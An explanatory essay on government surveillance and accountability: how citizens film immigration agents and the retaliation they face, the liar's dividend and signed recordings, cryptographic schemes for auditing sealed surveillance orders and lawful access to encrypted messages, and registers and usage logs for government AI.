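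Courts can protect agents without banning people from filming them. The government said it had given Judge Menendez only summaries because it feared endangering individual agents. She replied that she would have let them testify under pseudonyms or in sealed documents, neither of which the government had requested. In Los Angeles, Judge Vera let a challenge proceed against an alleged department policy of treating the filming of agents as a criminal threat, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Los Angeles Press Club v. Kristi Noem*.

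The safety argument is stronger against apps that show agents' locations in real time. ICEBlock let iPhone users report sightings of agents anonymously and had more than a million users, by its creator's count. Bloomberg Government's *Apple Pulls ICE-Tracking Apps on Justice Department’s Urging* (2025) reports that Apple removed it and similar apps on 2 October 2025, citing information from law enforcement about safety risks. In a statement carried by iDrop News' *Apple Removes ICEBlock App Amid DOJ Pressure*, Attorney General Pam Bondi said that the Justice Department had demanded the removal and that the app was designed to put agents at risk. Google removed similar apps the same day for breaking its policies but said that the Justice Department had not approached it, according to Reuters' *Apple removes ICE tracking apps after pressure by Trump administration* (2025).

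A live map helps people avoid arrest, but it would also help someone planning an ambush. A video published an hour after a raid is just as good as evidence for holding officials to account, and it tells an attacker much less. But people who publish videos also have reason to worry, because the government got ICEBlock removed without a court ruling. It needed only the agreement of Apple, which controls what iPhone users can install.

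### Identifying the watchers

Khalili's case shows how an agency can pressure someone without charging him. In March 2026, ICE officers stopped him, photographed him and his number plate, and told him to stop following them. The next day he lost his membership of Global Entry, a fast-track border programme for approved travellers. The notice gave no reason, and he got his membership back after a journalist asked about it. State records show that law enforcement looked him up 55 times from March onwards, compared with twice before he began observing. Some of these searches may have been routine, such as an agent checking who was driving behind him. After prosecutors charged another activist over following ICE vehicles, Khalili's wife feared that agents would arrest him in front of their children, and he stopped observing.

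Others describe similar treatment. According to OPB's *A new lawsuit alleges DHS illegally tracked and intimidated observers* (2026), an agent in Maine told Colleen Fagan, who was filming him, that "we have a nice little database" and that she was now considered a domestic terrorist. Also in Maine, Xenia Pantos was driving a car that belonged to their spouse, Carly Williams, and stopped for a few minutes to watch agents. Hours later, Williams says, a caller from DHS told her that people who did this were going on a terrorist watch list. Pantos has been too frightened to observe since. When the couple returned from Canada two months later in Pantos's own car, a border officer asked Williams about her car.

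Many of these accounts come from people who are suing the government. But Todd Lyons, then acting head of ICE, confirmed part of them in an April 2026 letter to Congress, which Joffe-Block obtained. He wrote that the agency keeps information about people it encounters but does not arrest, and that at protests involving alleged crimes it collects biometric details of people it suspects of breaking the law or supporting those who do. He denied that ICE had a database of protesters. Biometric Update's *Class action challenges DHS use of facial recognition against protesters* reports that two ICE officials had earlier told Reuters about an internal system that records names, photographs, number plates and suspicious behaviour.

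The denial and the observers' accounts may both be true, because an agency does not need a separate list of protesters if it can search many existing databases together (data fusion). It can use a photograph of a number plate to find a name and address, and may then be able to find a travel record. FedScoop's *DHS-built surveillance apparatus to surge in year ahead, documents show* (2026) reports that the department has a purchasing agreement worth up to $1 billion with Palantir, whose software analyses large collections of data, and that its agents carry a face-recognition tool called Mobile Fortify. Observers have nothing comparable, which is the imbalance Schneier described.

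When AI makes people easy to identify, petty retaliation becomes practical, much as cheap AI labour makes it practical to prosecute opponents selectively. More capable AI could identify everyone at a protest and recommend a small penalty for each, such as a longer wait at the border. Few people would sue over such a penalty, and fewer could prove the motive. DHS staff already use AI to flag "connections to organizations of concern" in investigation documents, according to FedScoop's *Senate Democrats ask DHS watchdog to rein in agency’s surveillance use*.

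The lawsuits don't show how many observers have quit, and people willing to sue the federal government are probably harder to deter than most. In Minneapolis, the government argued that it could not have deterred the plaintiffs because they were still observing. Menendez rejected this argument because the legal test is whether the treatment would deter a person of ordinary firmness.

### Recordings that help prosecutors

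A video that clears one person may incriminate another, because someone filming a struggle can't record only the officers. The footage that supports Noor also shows a protester pulling a woman's leg to free her from an officer's grip, while others throw snow. Forcibly interfering with a federal officer is a crime, and prosecutors could use the same clip to look for the people involved.

Footage can also reveal where the person filming was. In June 2026, prosecutors charged 15 Minnesota activists with conspiring to impede or injure an officer, and one count concerned following ICE vehicles across a state line. In such a case, a clip shot through a windscreen would help prove that the person filming was in the car behind. Joffe-Block notes that many cases against activists have ended in dismissal or acquittal, but a defendant still has to find a lawyer and live with the charge until then.

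The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Congress in June that his department had already used face recognition on people gathered outside a detention centre in New Jersey. It could run the same software on videos that observers post themselves. Blurring bystanders' faces before publication would reduce this risk, but it would also give officials an excuse to claim that the video was doctored. An observer can answer that claim by keeping the original to show a court, provided nobody seizes it first.

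### Lists of officials

At a conference in 2015, M.C. McGrath presented ICWatch, a searchable database he had founded. It held profiles of about 27,000 people said to work in US intelligence, mostly copied from LinkedIn. Users could search for the name of a surveillance programme to find people who had mentioned it, and could piece together other code names, typical careers and the location of major facilities. The Baffler's *Watching the Watchers* describes ICWatch as an example of both the potential and the limits of sousveillance.

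The database selected people by the words they used. Someone who had written "prism", which is an ordinary word as well as the name of a surveillance programme, could appear in it without having worked in intelligence. Other people listed had left the field or worked in recruitment. Nobody has published an error rate, but if one profile in twenty were wrong, about 1,350 people would be listed by mistake.

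McGrath said that ICWatch was not a hit list, but in his talk he traced one analyst's career and showed photographs of the man's family and house, and an angry stranger could have done the same. The Baffler describes ICWatch's false matches as ironically fair, since the government's mass surveillance also catches innocent people. This is a poor defence, because a recruiter whom the database misidentifies did not design that surveillance and cannot stop it.

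ICWatch also recorded where people worked, which isn't evidence that they broke any rules, whereas a video of an arrest at least connects a person to an act. Observers could keep most of the video's value as evidence by publishing what the officer did and giving the officer's name only to a court or an inspector, if there is one they can trust. Face recognition would let citizens build much larger lists than McGrath's, and a small error rate would then affect many more people.

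### True recordings dismissed as fake

An official can also claim that a genuine recording is fake. This sounds more plausible the more people know about fake video. The benefit to the person making the claim is called the liar's dividend. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno measured it in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults in 2021 and 2022.

Participants learned about a real scandal in which one of four politicians had made insensitive or embarrassing remarks. Most read about it, but in two of the experiments some watched a video. The researchers then showed some participants an invented statement in which the politician falsely called the story fake. In one version, the politician stressed how hard it had become to know what was true, and in another, the politician blamed political opponents. Participants said whether they would support, defend, vote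 for or donate to the politician.

| How participants learned of the scandal | Claim stressing uncertainty | Claim blaming opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Text, average of four experiments | Support rose by 0.17 standard deviations | Support rose by 0.21 |
| Video, February 2021 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Video, November 2022 | No clear change | Support rose by 0.14 |

A single claim that the story was fake had a moderate effect. In the first experiment, about 44 per cent of those who read about the scandal and saw no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 per cent of those who also read the claim. EGAP's *How politicians’ claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability* reports that even voters from the other party became more favourable to the politician, and that calling the story fake worked better than staying silent or apologising.

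Video was therefore harder to deny, which helps citizens who film, but the evidence is getting old. Between the two video experiments, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes (realistic fakes made with AI) fell from 22 to 8 per cent. This may be why blaming opponents worked in the second experiment, though it also took place just after an election, when partisan feeling was strong. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) call the video results inconclusive and point out that the optimistic reading depends on the assumption that people readily believe what they see. That assumption gets weaker as convincing fakes become common.

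The false claims did not consistently make people doubt the scandal. Some participants apparently backed the politician while still believing the story, perhaps because he had given them a reason to take his side. If so, proving that a recording is genuine would remove only part of the liar's dividend. The experiments concerned offensive remarks, and voters may react differently to a killing. In Noor's case, the government accepted the videos as genuine but disputed what they showed.

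### Signed recordings

A camera can help to prove that a recording is genuine by signing it. The main standard for this is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the industry group behind it. It works roughly as follows:

1. The camera computes a hash of the recording, a short string that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the file.
2. It combines the hash with details such as the device, the time and sometimes the place.
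3. It signs this bundle with a secret key, and a certificate from the manufacturer or another authority vouches for the key.
4. Anyone who receives the file can recompute the hash, compare it with the signed one and check the certificate.

If someone trims the video, editing software that supports the standard adds a signed entry describing the change. A newspaper can then show what kind of camera recorded its clip and list its editors' changes.

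The signature shows where a file came from, but not what the scene meant. A correctly signed video of Tincher on the ground would still have left out the seconds before. Someone could also film a fake video on a high-quality screen and produce a correctly signed recording of it. Many real recordings will have no signature because the phone did not support the standard or a website removed the data. If signing becomes common, officials may start to treat every unsigned video as suspect, even if it is the only video of a killing.

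Provenance records can also endanger the person filming. If a phone signs everything with the same certificate, someone who posted a holiday video under her own name has linked herself to any clip of a raid she posts anonymously. The recorded time and location reveal when and where she was filming, and the manufacturer may know who bought the phone. Designers can reduce the risk by signing each recording with a new key and leaving out the location. A newspaper can also check the original privately and publish a copy under its own signature, but viewers then have to trust the newspaper, and some will not.

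### Protecting people who film

A right to record protects observers best when they can enforce it quickly and without first joining an organisation. Vera's order does let protected members stay anonymous until they ask the court to enforce it, when they must prove their membership. The government wanted the members to be named, but Vera refused, and he did not require them to wear anything that would identify them.

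Anonymous submission lets someone give a video to a journalist or lawyer without giving a name. It works best if the service never learns the sender's identity, because the service then has no name to surrender. The government has used an administrative subpoena, which does not need a judge's approval in advance, to seek the identity of a Californian who runs an Instagram account about ICE activity. But anonymity can weaken a case. Menendez trusted Tincher's account partly because witnesses had put their names to it under penalty of perjury, and an anonymous clip has no witness to explain what happened before the recording began. Courts can reduce this problem by letting witnesses testify under pseudonyms, as Menendez offered to do for the agents.

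Someone who takes an encrypted phone can't read its contents without the passcode, but encryption does not hide a face or a number plate. That protection matters at a border, where officers held the Maine couple's phones for about an hour.

Storing several independent copies protects the recording. If a phone uploads video as it films to services run by different organisations, preferably in different countries, an officer cannot destroy the evidence by seizing or breaking the phone. Having several people film the same event helps even more. Their videos may cover each other's gaps, a forger would have to produce fakes that agree from every angle, and a government would find it harder to get rid of several observers than one.

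None of this would have prevented the searches for Khalili's name and number plate. He knows about them because the state counted the searches and gave him the count when he asked. Federal databases are less open, and the free-speech organisation FIRE is suing the department and ICE for records that would show whether they keep a database of protesters.

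## How can secret surveillance be audited without revealing the secrets?

An agency can prove to the public that it followed a court order without revealing whom the order concerns. Researchers have tested much of the necessary cryptography at roughly the scale of the US federal courts, and it is fast enough to use. But such a proof covers only what the agency recorded. If an analyst searches a database and leaves no record, cryptography cannot reveal the search, so some designs make access to the data depend on an entry in a public log.

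### Sealed orders

In the United States, police who want a suspect's emails can ask a federal judge for an order. If the judge signs it, the police take it to the company that holds the data, which either complies or asks the judge to narrow or cancel the order. The judge often seals the order from the public and forbids the company to tell the suspect. This secrecy makes sense because a suspect who knew about the order could change her behaviour and ruin the investigation.

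The same secrecy protects officials who break the rules. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park et al., 2018) cites the 2016 arrest of a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of wiretapping a love interest and forging judges' signatures for about a year to keep the wiretap running.

Sealing surveillance orders causes problems even when everyone is honest. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge who ruled on requests for such orders, observed that judges often forget to unseal them once the seals expire. Targets cannot appeal against orders they don't know about, companies save money by complying, and police avoid appeals that might set an unwelcome precedent. Higher courts therefore give judges almost no guidance on what the law allows. The public also can't tell how much surveillance there is. Google received 27,850 requests from US law enforcement in 2016, affecting 57,392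 accounts, but these figures are public only because Google chose to publish them.

Getting old records unsealed is slow. The journalist Jason Leopold petitioned the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in 2013. The court's *In the Matter of the Application of Jason Leopold* describes a request covering almost twenty years of applications and orders from closed investigations. The effort took nine years, according to *Federal court issues win for public access* by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which was a party to the case. Appeals judges in Washington have since told prosecutors to justify secrecy more carefully. But after a further ruling in February 2026, Rosen and Sujeeth (2026) warned in *DC Circ. Gag Order Rulings Reveal A Digital Privacy Paradox* that the public may never learn whether prosecutors did so.

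Smith proposed attaching a public cover sheet to every sealed order, stating the kind of data, the suspected crime, how long the seal lasts and the reasons for the seal. People could then count the orders and ask for each one when its seal expired. But a careful criminal could read the cover sheets too, and in a district with little crime, just learning that a judge had approved surveillance might alert a gang.

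### Commitments, logs and proofs

Frankle and colleagues wanted to give the public more assurance than a cover sheet while telling criminals less. Their design combines four cryptographic tools.

A **commitment** is a published string that lets people check later whether a secret record has been changed. To commit to a secret surveillance order, a judge adds a long random number to it, computes a hash of the two together, and publishes only the hash. Without the random number, a suspect could hash a guess, such as an order naming his own email address, and see whether it matched. When the seal expires, the judge publishes the order and the number, and anyone can recompute the hash, which will differ from the published one if she has changed a word.

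A **public log** is a list that anyone can read and from which nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. *SoK* (Hicks, 2023), a survey of such logs, describes the usual method. A program hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until a single hash covers the whole list. Someone who kept last month's final hash can check that this month's list still contains everything the old one did. Readers also have to compare their final hashes, because a dishonest operator might show them different lists. The log prevents backdating, so police who searched an account on Monday could not produce a warrant on Friday and claim that a judge had signed it on Sunday.

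A **zero-knowledge proof** shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose you want to convince a doubtful colour-blind friend that a red ball and a green ball are different. He puts them behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, then shows them to you again and asks whether he did. If the balls were identical, you would have to guess, and your chance of guessing right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, he is convinced that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

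Police need a similar proof about two commitments. The judge has posted *c₁*, which hides the email address she approved, and the police have posted *c₂*, which hides the address they sent to the company. The judge gives the police her random number with the order. The police then prove that they know an address *m₁* and a random number that together produce *c₁*, that they know an address *m₂* and a random number that together produce *c₂*, and that *m₁* = *m₂*. Readers learn that the police asked for the account the judge approved, but not whose account it is. The proof is a 287-byte file that anyone can check without questioning the police.

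**Secure multi-party computation** lets several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs. Courts can use it to publish the total number of surveillance orders they have issued while each court keeps its own number secret.

### Adding up secret numbers

Suppose three courts have issued 12, 7 and 21 orders. They add modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits of any sum. Each court splits its number into three shares, choosing two at random and setting the third so that all three add up to its number. The first court's shares are 55, 31 and 26, which add up to 112, or 12 modulo 100.

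| | Sent to server X | Sent to server Y | Sent to server Z | Secret number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court A | 55 | 31 | 26 | 12 |
| Court B | 90 | 4 | 13 | 7 |
| Court C | 40 | 60 | 21 | 21 |
| Total, modulo 100 | 85 | 95 | 60 | 40 |

Each server adds up the shares it received and publishes only the total. The three totals are 85, 95 and 60. Their sum is 240, which is 40 modulo 100, and 40 is the correct number of orders.

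Server X sees 55, 90 and 40, which are meaningless on their own. If X and Y combined their shares, they would know only that two of court A's shares add up to 86. The missing share could be anything from 0 to 99, so court A's number could also be anything from 0 to 99. All three servers would have to cheat together to recover it.

The published sum can still reveal a court's number. Courts A and B could together subtract their own counts, 12 and 7, from 40 and learn that court C issued 21 orders. This is much less of a problem with hundreds of courts. The courts also have to choose a modulus larger than any possible total, since 140 orders would also have appeared as 40. The method does not stop a court from entering a false number.

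### From a judge's order to public statistics

Frankle and colleagues assume that courts follow the procedure, although their staff may be curious about other courts' cases. They assume that police and companies may cheat. The system works as follows:

1. The judge signs an order and posts a commitment to it, together with the date on which the seal expires. She can add other details, such as the type of crime.
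2. The police send the order to the company. They post a commitment to their request and a proof that it matches the order.
3. The company checks the judge's signature and the commitment that the police posted, then hands over the data. It posts a commitment to what it supplied and a proof that it supplied only what the order covers.
4. Anyone can check the proofs. When the seal expires, anyone can ask the court to open its commitment, and everyone can see if the court refuses.
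5. Every few months, the courts jointly compute statistics, such as the number of orders for data from Google or the number of judges who issued more than ten of them.

This system would have made it harder for the Brooklyn prosecutor to deceive a company. No judge would have posted a commitment to the forged orders, so the log would have contained nothing for a proof to match.

Identifying the order behind a request may reveal too much, including which judge approved the request and when. Police can instead prove that the request matches one of the latest 1,000 orders without revealing which one. A judge can sign her commitment in a way that shows only that it came from a court in her region. Each option protects the investigation by giving the public less information, and the courts would have to decide how much to withhold.

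The programs that Frankle and colleagues built can prove only simple facts, such as that two commitments match or that one of them matches some member of a group. To prove that a company released only the data covered by an order, someone would first have to express the order's limits in terms that a program can check, which is often hard to do with legal language. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) calls the difference between formal proofs and what people intend a "semantic gap", and proposes closing it with an AI auditor that runs inside a protected part of a processor.

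### How fast it runs

About 900 federal judges would have to contribute to the statistics. If they all took part equally in the computation, the work would grow with the square of their number, and a single judge who went offline would halt it. The researchers' design instead has each judge split her figures into twelve shares and send one to each of twelve regional appeals courts, whose servers compute the statistics. A judge's figures stay secret as long as at least one of the twelve courts is honest and nobody has broken into its server.

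| Task | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up orders, all judges taking part equally | 300 judges | Nearly 8 minutes |
| Adding up orders, with twelve appeals courts doing the work | 1,000 judges | Under 20 seconds |
| Creating a proof | Up to 1,000 orders in the group | A few seconds to about 2 minutes |
| Checking that two commitments match | 2 commitments | A few milliseconds |
| Checking that a request matches one of a group of orders | 1,000 orders | About a third of a second |

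Questions such as how many judges issued more than ten orders took much longer to answer. When the appeals courts did the computation, the system could answer them for nearly 250 judges in the time the equal arrangement needed for 35, but large tests still took tens of minutes. That delay would be acceptable for a few statistics published once or twice a year.

The researchers got these results by simulating the courts on one computer with invented data, and the times for the appeals courts leave out the sending of shares. Real courts would have slower connections and staff who make mistakes. Still, investigators would need at most a few minutes to create a proof, and they often spend hours or days on the paperwork for an order.

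The set-up is a more serious weakness. Someone must first generate the keys for making and checking proofs, using random numbers that must then be destroyed. Anyone who kept those numbers could produce valid-looking proofs of false statements. Frankle and colleagues suggest that several institutions generate the keys jointly, such as the Supreme Court and bodies from other branches of government. The keys are then safe if at least one institution behaves honestly. This works well in a country with independent institutions, but a ruler who controlled all of them could forge proofs without detection. Adding a bar association or a foreign university to the group would help.

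### Searches that nobody logs

The log can be intact and still contain false entries. Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that no technology can guarantee that entries correspond to real events, and their timings and proofs assume that people log honestly. To catch false entries, they rely on police and companies being able to check each other. If police send a company a request that differs from the one they logged, the company can see this and tell the judge. If the company fails to log what it supplied, the police can report it. Each has some reason to report the other, because silence would look like negligence or complicity.

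But if the police and the company collude, they can post nothing to the log. Frankle and colleagues rely on the criminal trial to catch this, since a judge can ask whether the log contains the right entries before admitting the evidence. That helps only if there is a trial. Intelligence agencies often collect information that they never intend to show a court, and an official can blackmail a rival without taking them to trial.

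Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the US government collect the communications of foreigners abroad, which inevitably include messages to and from Americans. FBI staff can search this material for Americans without a warrant. Lawfare reports that the surveillance court found the FBI's 2018 procedures did not meet the legal duty to keep records of these searches, and that an appeals court agreed. In 2019 the FBI changed its systems to make staff record their reasons for searching, but significant violations continued in 2020 and 2021, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General.

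Congress later wrote stricter requirements into law, but in August 2024 Justice Department officials discovered that FBI staff had been using a filtering tool that bypassed those requirements. Nobody counted or audited the searches of Americans made with this tool, recorded the reasons for them or obtained the required approvals, according to the Brennan Center, which campaigns against warrantless searches. The American Prospect (2026) reports that the surveillance court has ordered the agencies to re-engineer such tools, but the ruling was still secret in May 2026.

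Record-keeping did some good. Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (2025) reports that the Justice Department's inspector general said changes by the FBI and Congress had "significantly reduced" improper searches. But Just Security points out that the published totals include only known searches, so nobody can say how many the FBI made in 2024 and 2025 or what share of them complied with the law. Cryptographic proofs attached to the recorded searches would not have revealed the missing ones, and might even have made them harder to suspect by showing that the existing records were in order.

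No company could have reported these searches, because the FBI was searching data the government already had. This limits how far Frankle and colleagues' design would apply to a state with advanced AI. Such a state could learn much more from the data it already holds, so it would need to ask companies for less, and companies would have less of its surveillance to report.

Unlogged acts are easiest to prevent when someone else has to see a log entry before the act can succeed. Web browsers provide the best working example. A website proves its identity with a certificate, and a criminal or a government that obtained a false one could impersonate the site. Google's Chrome browser therefore rejects any certificate that doesn't appear in at least two public logs. Hicks warns that this success is hard to copy, because Google designed the system, had an interest in keeping it running and controlled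 the dominant browser. When an agency searches its own database, no outside body can block an unlogged search unless the law creates one and gives it control of the data.

### Access that depends on publication

A gatekeeper can control police access to encrypted messages because the police don't already have them in readable form. In end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys, so the company can't hand over readable messages. Governments have often asked for key escrow, in which a trusted authority keeps spare keys. But a thief or corrupt official who copied those keys could read messages without leaving a trace.

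*Harm reduction for cryptographic backdoors* (Kleppmann, 2021) proposes that a target's phone hand over messages only if the warrant has an entry in a public log. When a messaging company accepts a warrant, it posts an entry giving the country, the type of crime, the dates and a cryptographic commitment to the identity of a single device. It then sends the phone a proof that the entry is in the log. If the proof is valid, the app uploads the messages for the police without alerting the owner. Because each entry covers one device, mass surveillance would require a visibly enormous log. An oversight board in each country sees the real warrants and can stop abuse.

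The scheme is simple, but it requires a lot of trust in the messaging company. The company writes the app, so it could send selected users a version that skips the check. Kleppmann would also let the company add fake entries to hide the exact number of warrants. The fakes can only exaggerate the amount of surveillance, but if the company routinely posted millions of them, the public could not notice a real increase. Only the board would know, and Kleppmann admits that the board might become too docile.

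Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer, in *Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems*, try to enforce publication with cryptography. In their simpler design, the police get a warrant from a judge, then activate it by posting an encrypted version to a public log, along with some information about it and a proof that it complies with a fixed policy, such as a cap on the number of targets. Every phone regularly fetches the latest post. When someone sends a message, the phone encrypts it twice, once for the recipient and once for the police. The police can open their copy only if an active warrant covers the message. Otherwise, the copy reveals nothing about the message's contents. The sender's phone can't tell whether the police can open their copy.

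This works only for messages sent after the police activate the warrant, as with a traditional wiretap, but after an attack investigators usually want older messages. Green and colleagues describe a design that would unlock those messages, using a form of encryption in which the key is a proof that the warrant is on the log. Nobody knows how to build that kind of encryption in general, and it probably doesn't exist. They also prove that any system meeting their definition for older messages could be used to build a closely related form of this encryption.

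*Universally Composable Auditable Surveillance*, by Fetzer, Klooß and colleagues, avoids this obstacle by relying on people again. Its system splits a master key among the members of a changing committee, who help to unlock a user's secret only after checking that the police have a valid warrant. The messaging company holds another part of each user's secret. Committee members stay anonymous until they have done their work, which makes them hard to bribe or threaten. The system records every access, but its encrypted files are too large for practical use.

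### The danger to encryption

Many security experts object to every system of this kind. They argue that encryption protects everyone, including journalists, businesses and governments, and that any mechanism that gives the police access will eventually give it to someone else. Spies and corrupt employees have already abused wiretapping systems. A working group convened by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, found no promising way to balance the various concerns while giving police access to messages in transit.

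Green and colleagues do not claim to have answered this objection. They study whether access can be made safe, take no position on whether governments should demand it, and say they are not proposing their designs for real-world use. Even a system that meets their definition of safety can be abused. It only makes the abuse visible, so that operators can then replace the keys. They think their result about older messages may mean that any system able to unlock such messages is inherently open to abuse. They add that determined criminals could defeat even a perfect system by first encrypting their messages with other software. Kleppmann is more willing to compromise. He notes that police already break into phones through undisclosed software flaws, with no public record, and he considers a logged back door less harmful.

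Both designs assume that somebody will act when the log reveals abuse. If a government later takes control of the courts and the oversight board, the log may show thousands of warrants against its opponents, and the police will still be able to read their messages. Ordinary end-to-end encryption doesn't depend on the government's good behaviour. That is a strong reason not to build police access to encrypted messages in a country whose institutions might fail, and one can seldom be sure in advance which countries those are. Logging is much easier to justify where the state already has access, as with emails stored by a company, because the log adds a check without giving the state new access.

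### Proving obedience to a secret rule

Sometimes the rules for surveillance are secret, as well as the details of each case. A government might argue that terrorists could exploit a published account of when its agencies may read messages. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (Goldwasser and Park, 2017) shows how an agency could prove that it obeyed a rule the public cannot read.

The agency commits to the rule as well as to its records. If *R* is the rule and *m* is a record of a search, the agency proves that *R(m)* is true, meaning that the search satisfies the rule, without revealing *R* or *m*. The log prevents the agency from backdating a record or secretly replacing the rule. Goldwasser and Park also describe a version in which an agency must pay a fee that depends on a record's contents, such as a penalty for a violation, while the contents stay secret. Their system could run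 on Ethereum, a public blockchain that no single government operates.

A valid proof does not show that the rule itself is adequate. Suppose one agency's rule requires a judge's approval for every search, and another's requires only its director's. Both agencies can produce valid proofs, and outsiders cannot tell the two rules apart. Somebody independent therefore has to read the rule and say publicly whether it is acceptable. The cryptography can then let everyone verify that the agency is still following the approved rule.

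Even a public and sensible rule can permit abuse. The governor who had her tax inspectors target a rival's donors could have produced a valid proof for every case. A warrant may be valid even if its target is a journalist who has only embarrassed a minister. *Seldom* (2024) describes an anonymity network that would let police identify selected users. One of its conditions for acceptable access is that whoever decides on a request must be able to refuse it when the target is a critic or whistleblower who poses no danger to the public.

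### Adoption so far

In 2018, Frankle and his co-authors were exploring a prototype with individual federal judges, according to MIT News' *Holding law-enforcement accountable for electronic surveillance*. Judge Smith, whose cover sheet had inspired the design, hoped that court administrators would embrace it. As of October 2026, there is no sign that any court or agency has adopted the system or any of its successors. Given the test results, running time and the price of computers seem unlikely to be the reason.

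Incentives are a more plausible obstacle to adoption. The system would expose the work of the people who would have to install it, and a court that already trusts its own procedures may see little benefit in proving anything to outsiders. The targets of surveillance, who would benefit most, don't know they are being watched. Hicks notes that existing oversight is often small in scale. In Britain, for example, the commissioner who audits official requests for telephone and internet records inspects a limited number of offices, and cryptographic logs could extend such checks to far more.

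However, logs should not replace the inspectors. Hicks cites research on English local authorities, where the government abolished formal audits and required councils to publish their data instead. Accountability weakened because citizens lacked the time and background knowledge to analyse the data. The same research suggests that publication can help more where official auditors are corrupt, since it lets others bypass them.

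### More effective and more accountable surveillance

In a talk at an effective altruism conference, Garfinkel (2018) argued that technology can reduce how much security a government must give up to gain privacy or accountability. People who debate surveillance usually take this trade-off for granted. Garfinkel fears that governments will collect and exploit ever more data until they become authoritarian. He also fears that cheap engineered viruses or drone swarms will let small groups kill many people, and that only very effective surveillance could stop them.

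His example is a police officer who wants to know whether a bag contains a bomb. If she opens it, she sees everything else inside, but if she leaves it closed, she may miss the bomb. A sniffer dog mostly solves this problem because an accurate dog reveals only whether there is a bomb. The bag's owner can also see that the officer used a dog and hear whether it barked.

Garfinkel thinks software can play the same role. A program can examine records so that no human has to, and it can log what it does more reliably than an analyst would. It also wouldn't spy on former partners, which analysts at the National Security Agency have done often enough for the practice to have a nickname, LOVEINT. Garfinkel gives the example of police searching for someone who has robbed several banks. Police have traditionally collected the records of every phone near each bank, which can involve tens of thousands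 of people, and looked for a number that appears every time. With secure multi-party computation, the phone companies could find that number without handing over the other records. He believes Estonia has used a similar method to detect tax fraud without collecting companies' private accounts.

Garfinkel is right that some trade-offs are less rigid than they look, and the tests by Frankle and colleagues support him. But a sniffer dog protects privacy only because its handlers trained it to find explosives. A government could use an equally precise program to find everyone who has attended an opposition meeting, and the program would respect everyone else's privacy. Greater precision might make such a search easier to defend, because officials could truthfully say they had looked at nothing irrelevant. His Estonian example is also a tool for the state to watch its taxpayers, and no comparable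 tool for watching the state seems to be in use.

In the governor's case, a court could order the tax office to use the same mathematics to compare its list of 400 investigations with the rival's list of donors. This joint computation would reveal only the number of names on both lists. The result, 360, would show that most of the people investigated were the rival's donors, without publishing anyone's tax affairs. To prevent the tax office from entering a false list, the law could make a tax letter invalid unless it carried the number of an entry in a public log. Each taxpayer could then check her own letter and refuse to answer if it wasn't logged, and a court could throw out the case.

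## How could a government's own use of AI be audited?

Someone auditing a government's use of AI has to learn which systems exist, obtain records of what officials did with them, find any abuse in those records, and check that the models behave as the agency claims. Public registers help auditors identify civilian systems, and engineers have built tools for the other three tasks. Most of these tools require someone outside the agency to hold part of the evidence, which is hard to arrange when a government runs its own model on its own computers.

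### Which systems exist

The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom each have a scheme for listing the AI that public bodies use. US federal agencies have had to compile inventories since a 2020 executive order, and a memorandum from the White House budget office renewed the requirement in April 2025. The EU's AI Act will require suppliers to register systems in areas it treats as high-risk, such as welfare and policing, and public bodies to register their use of those systems. UK central government departments publish records under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard that describe what a tool does, what data it uses and how staff review its results.

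| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the scheme lists | Federal agencies' uses of AI, updated every year | High-risk systems and the public bodies that use them | Tools that deal with the public or strongly influence decisions about it |
| Defence and intelligence | The Department of Defense and intelligence agencies need not publish a list, and other agencies can omit national security systems | Outside the law altogether | Departments can withhold information on national security grounds |
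| Police | Federal agencies take part but can omit sensitive uses; state and local forces fall outside the scheme | Police, migration and border systems go into a section that only regulators can read | Forces take part only if they choose to |

Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A smuggler who knew how customs software picked containers for inspection could pack his own to avoid being picked. The EU's closed section handles such cases better than a plain exemption would, because a regulator outside the police at least learns that the system exists. But all three schemes let armed forces and intelligence agencies, the bodies whose AI matters most for holding power, stay off the public list.

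Even a complete inventory of AI tools would leave out the instructions officials give them. In the invented case of the governor who had her tax office investigate a rival's donors, the entry might read "selects tax returns for examination", which would have been accurate both before and after her instruction. General-purpose models make this problem worse because a single entry for a chatbot covers everything from drafting a memo to ranking dissidents.

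An auditor can look for unlisted systems in purchasing records. Forethought suggests that a watchdog group build an automated tracker of executive orders, agency directives, purchasing decisions and changes in classification, and file systematic freedom-of-information requests for contracts and usage logs. The Intercept's lawsuit over the Pentagon's AI contracts shows that this approach can work. It works less well when an agency's staff build a system from an open-weight model, whose developer has published its parameters for anyone to run, because there may be no purchase to find.

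### Records of use

A useful log would record who gave an instruction and when, which version of the model received it, what data the model used, what it produced and whether anyone acted on the result. Forethought wants US law to require comprehensive logs of government AI use and to make them federal records, which officials cannot legally destroy without permission.

The US National Archives tells agencies to keep AI usage and results as records if staff rely on them for a decision, use them in official business or build them into an agency system, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. But each agency decides where personal convenience ends and official business begins. An official who asks a chatbot which journalists have criticised his minister, and then makes a phone call, can easily convince himself that the query was not official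 business and needs no record.

In October 2026 Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House judiciary and oversight committees, wrote to Donald Trump about reports that he had spent hours talking to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, during a meeting with Musk in December 2025. He had reportedly asked it how Venezuelans would respond to the capture of Nicolás Maduro. Raskin and Garcia argued that the prompts and answers belong to the public under the Presidential Records Act of 1978. They asked for a closed briefing by 11 November on how the White House retains such records, what is in its vendor contracts and how it detects staff who break the rules.

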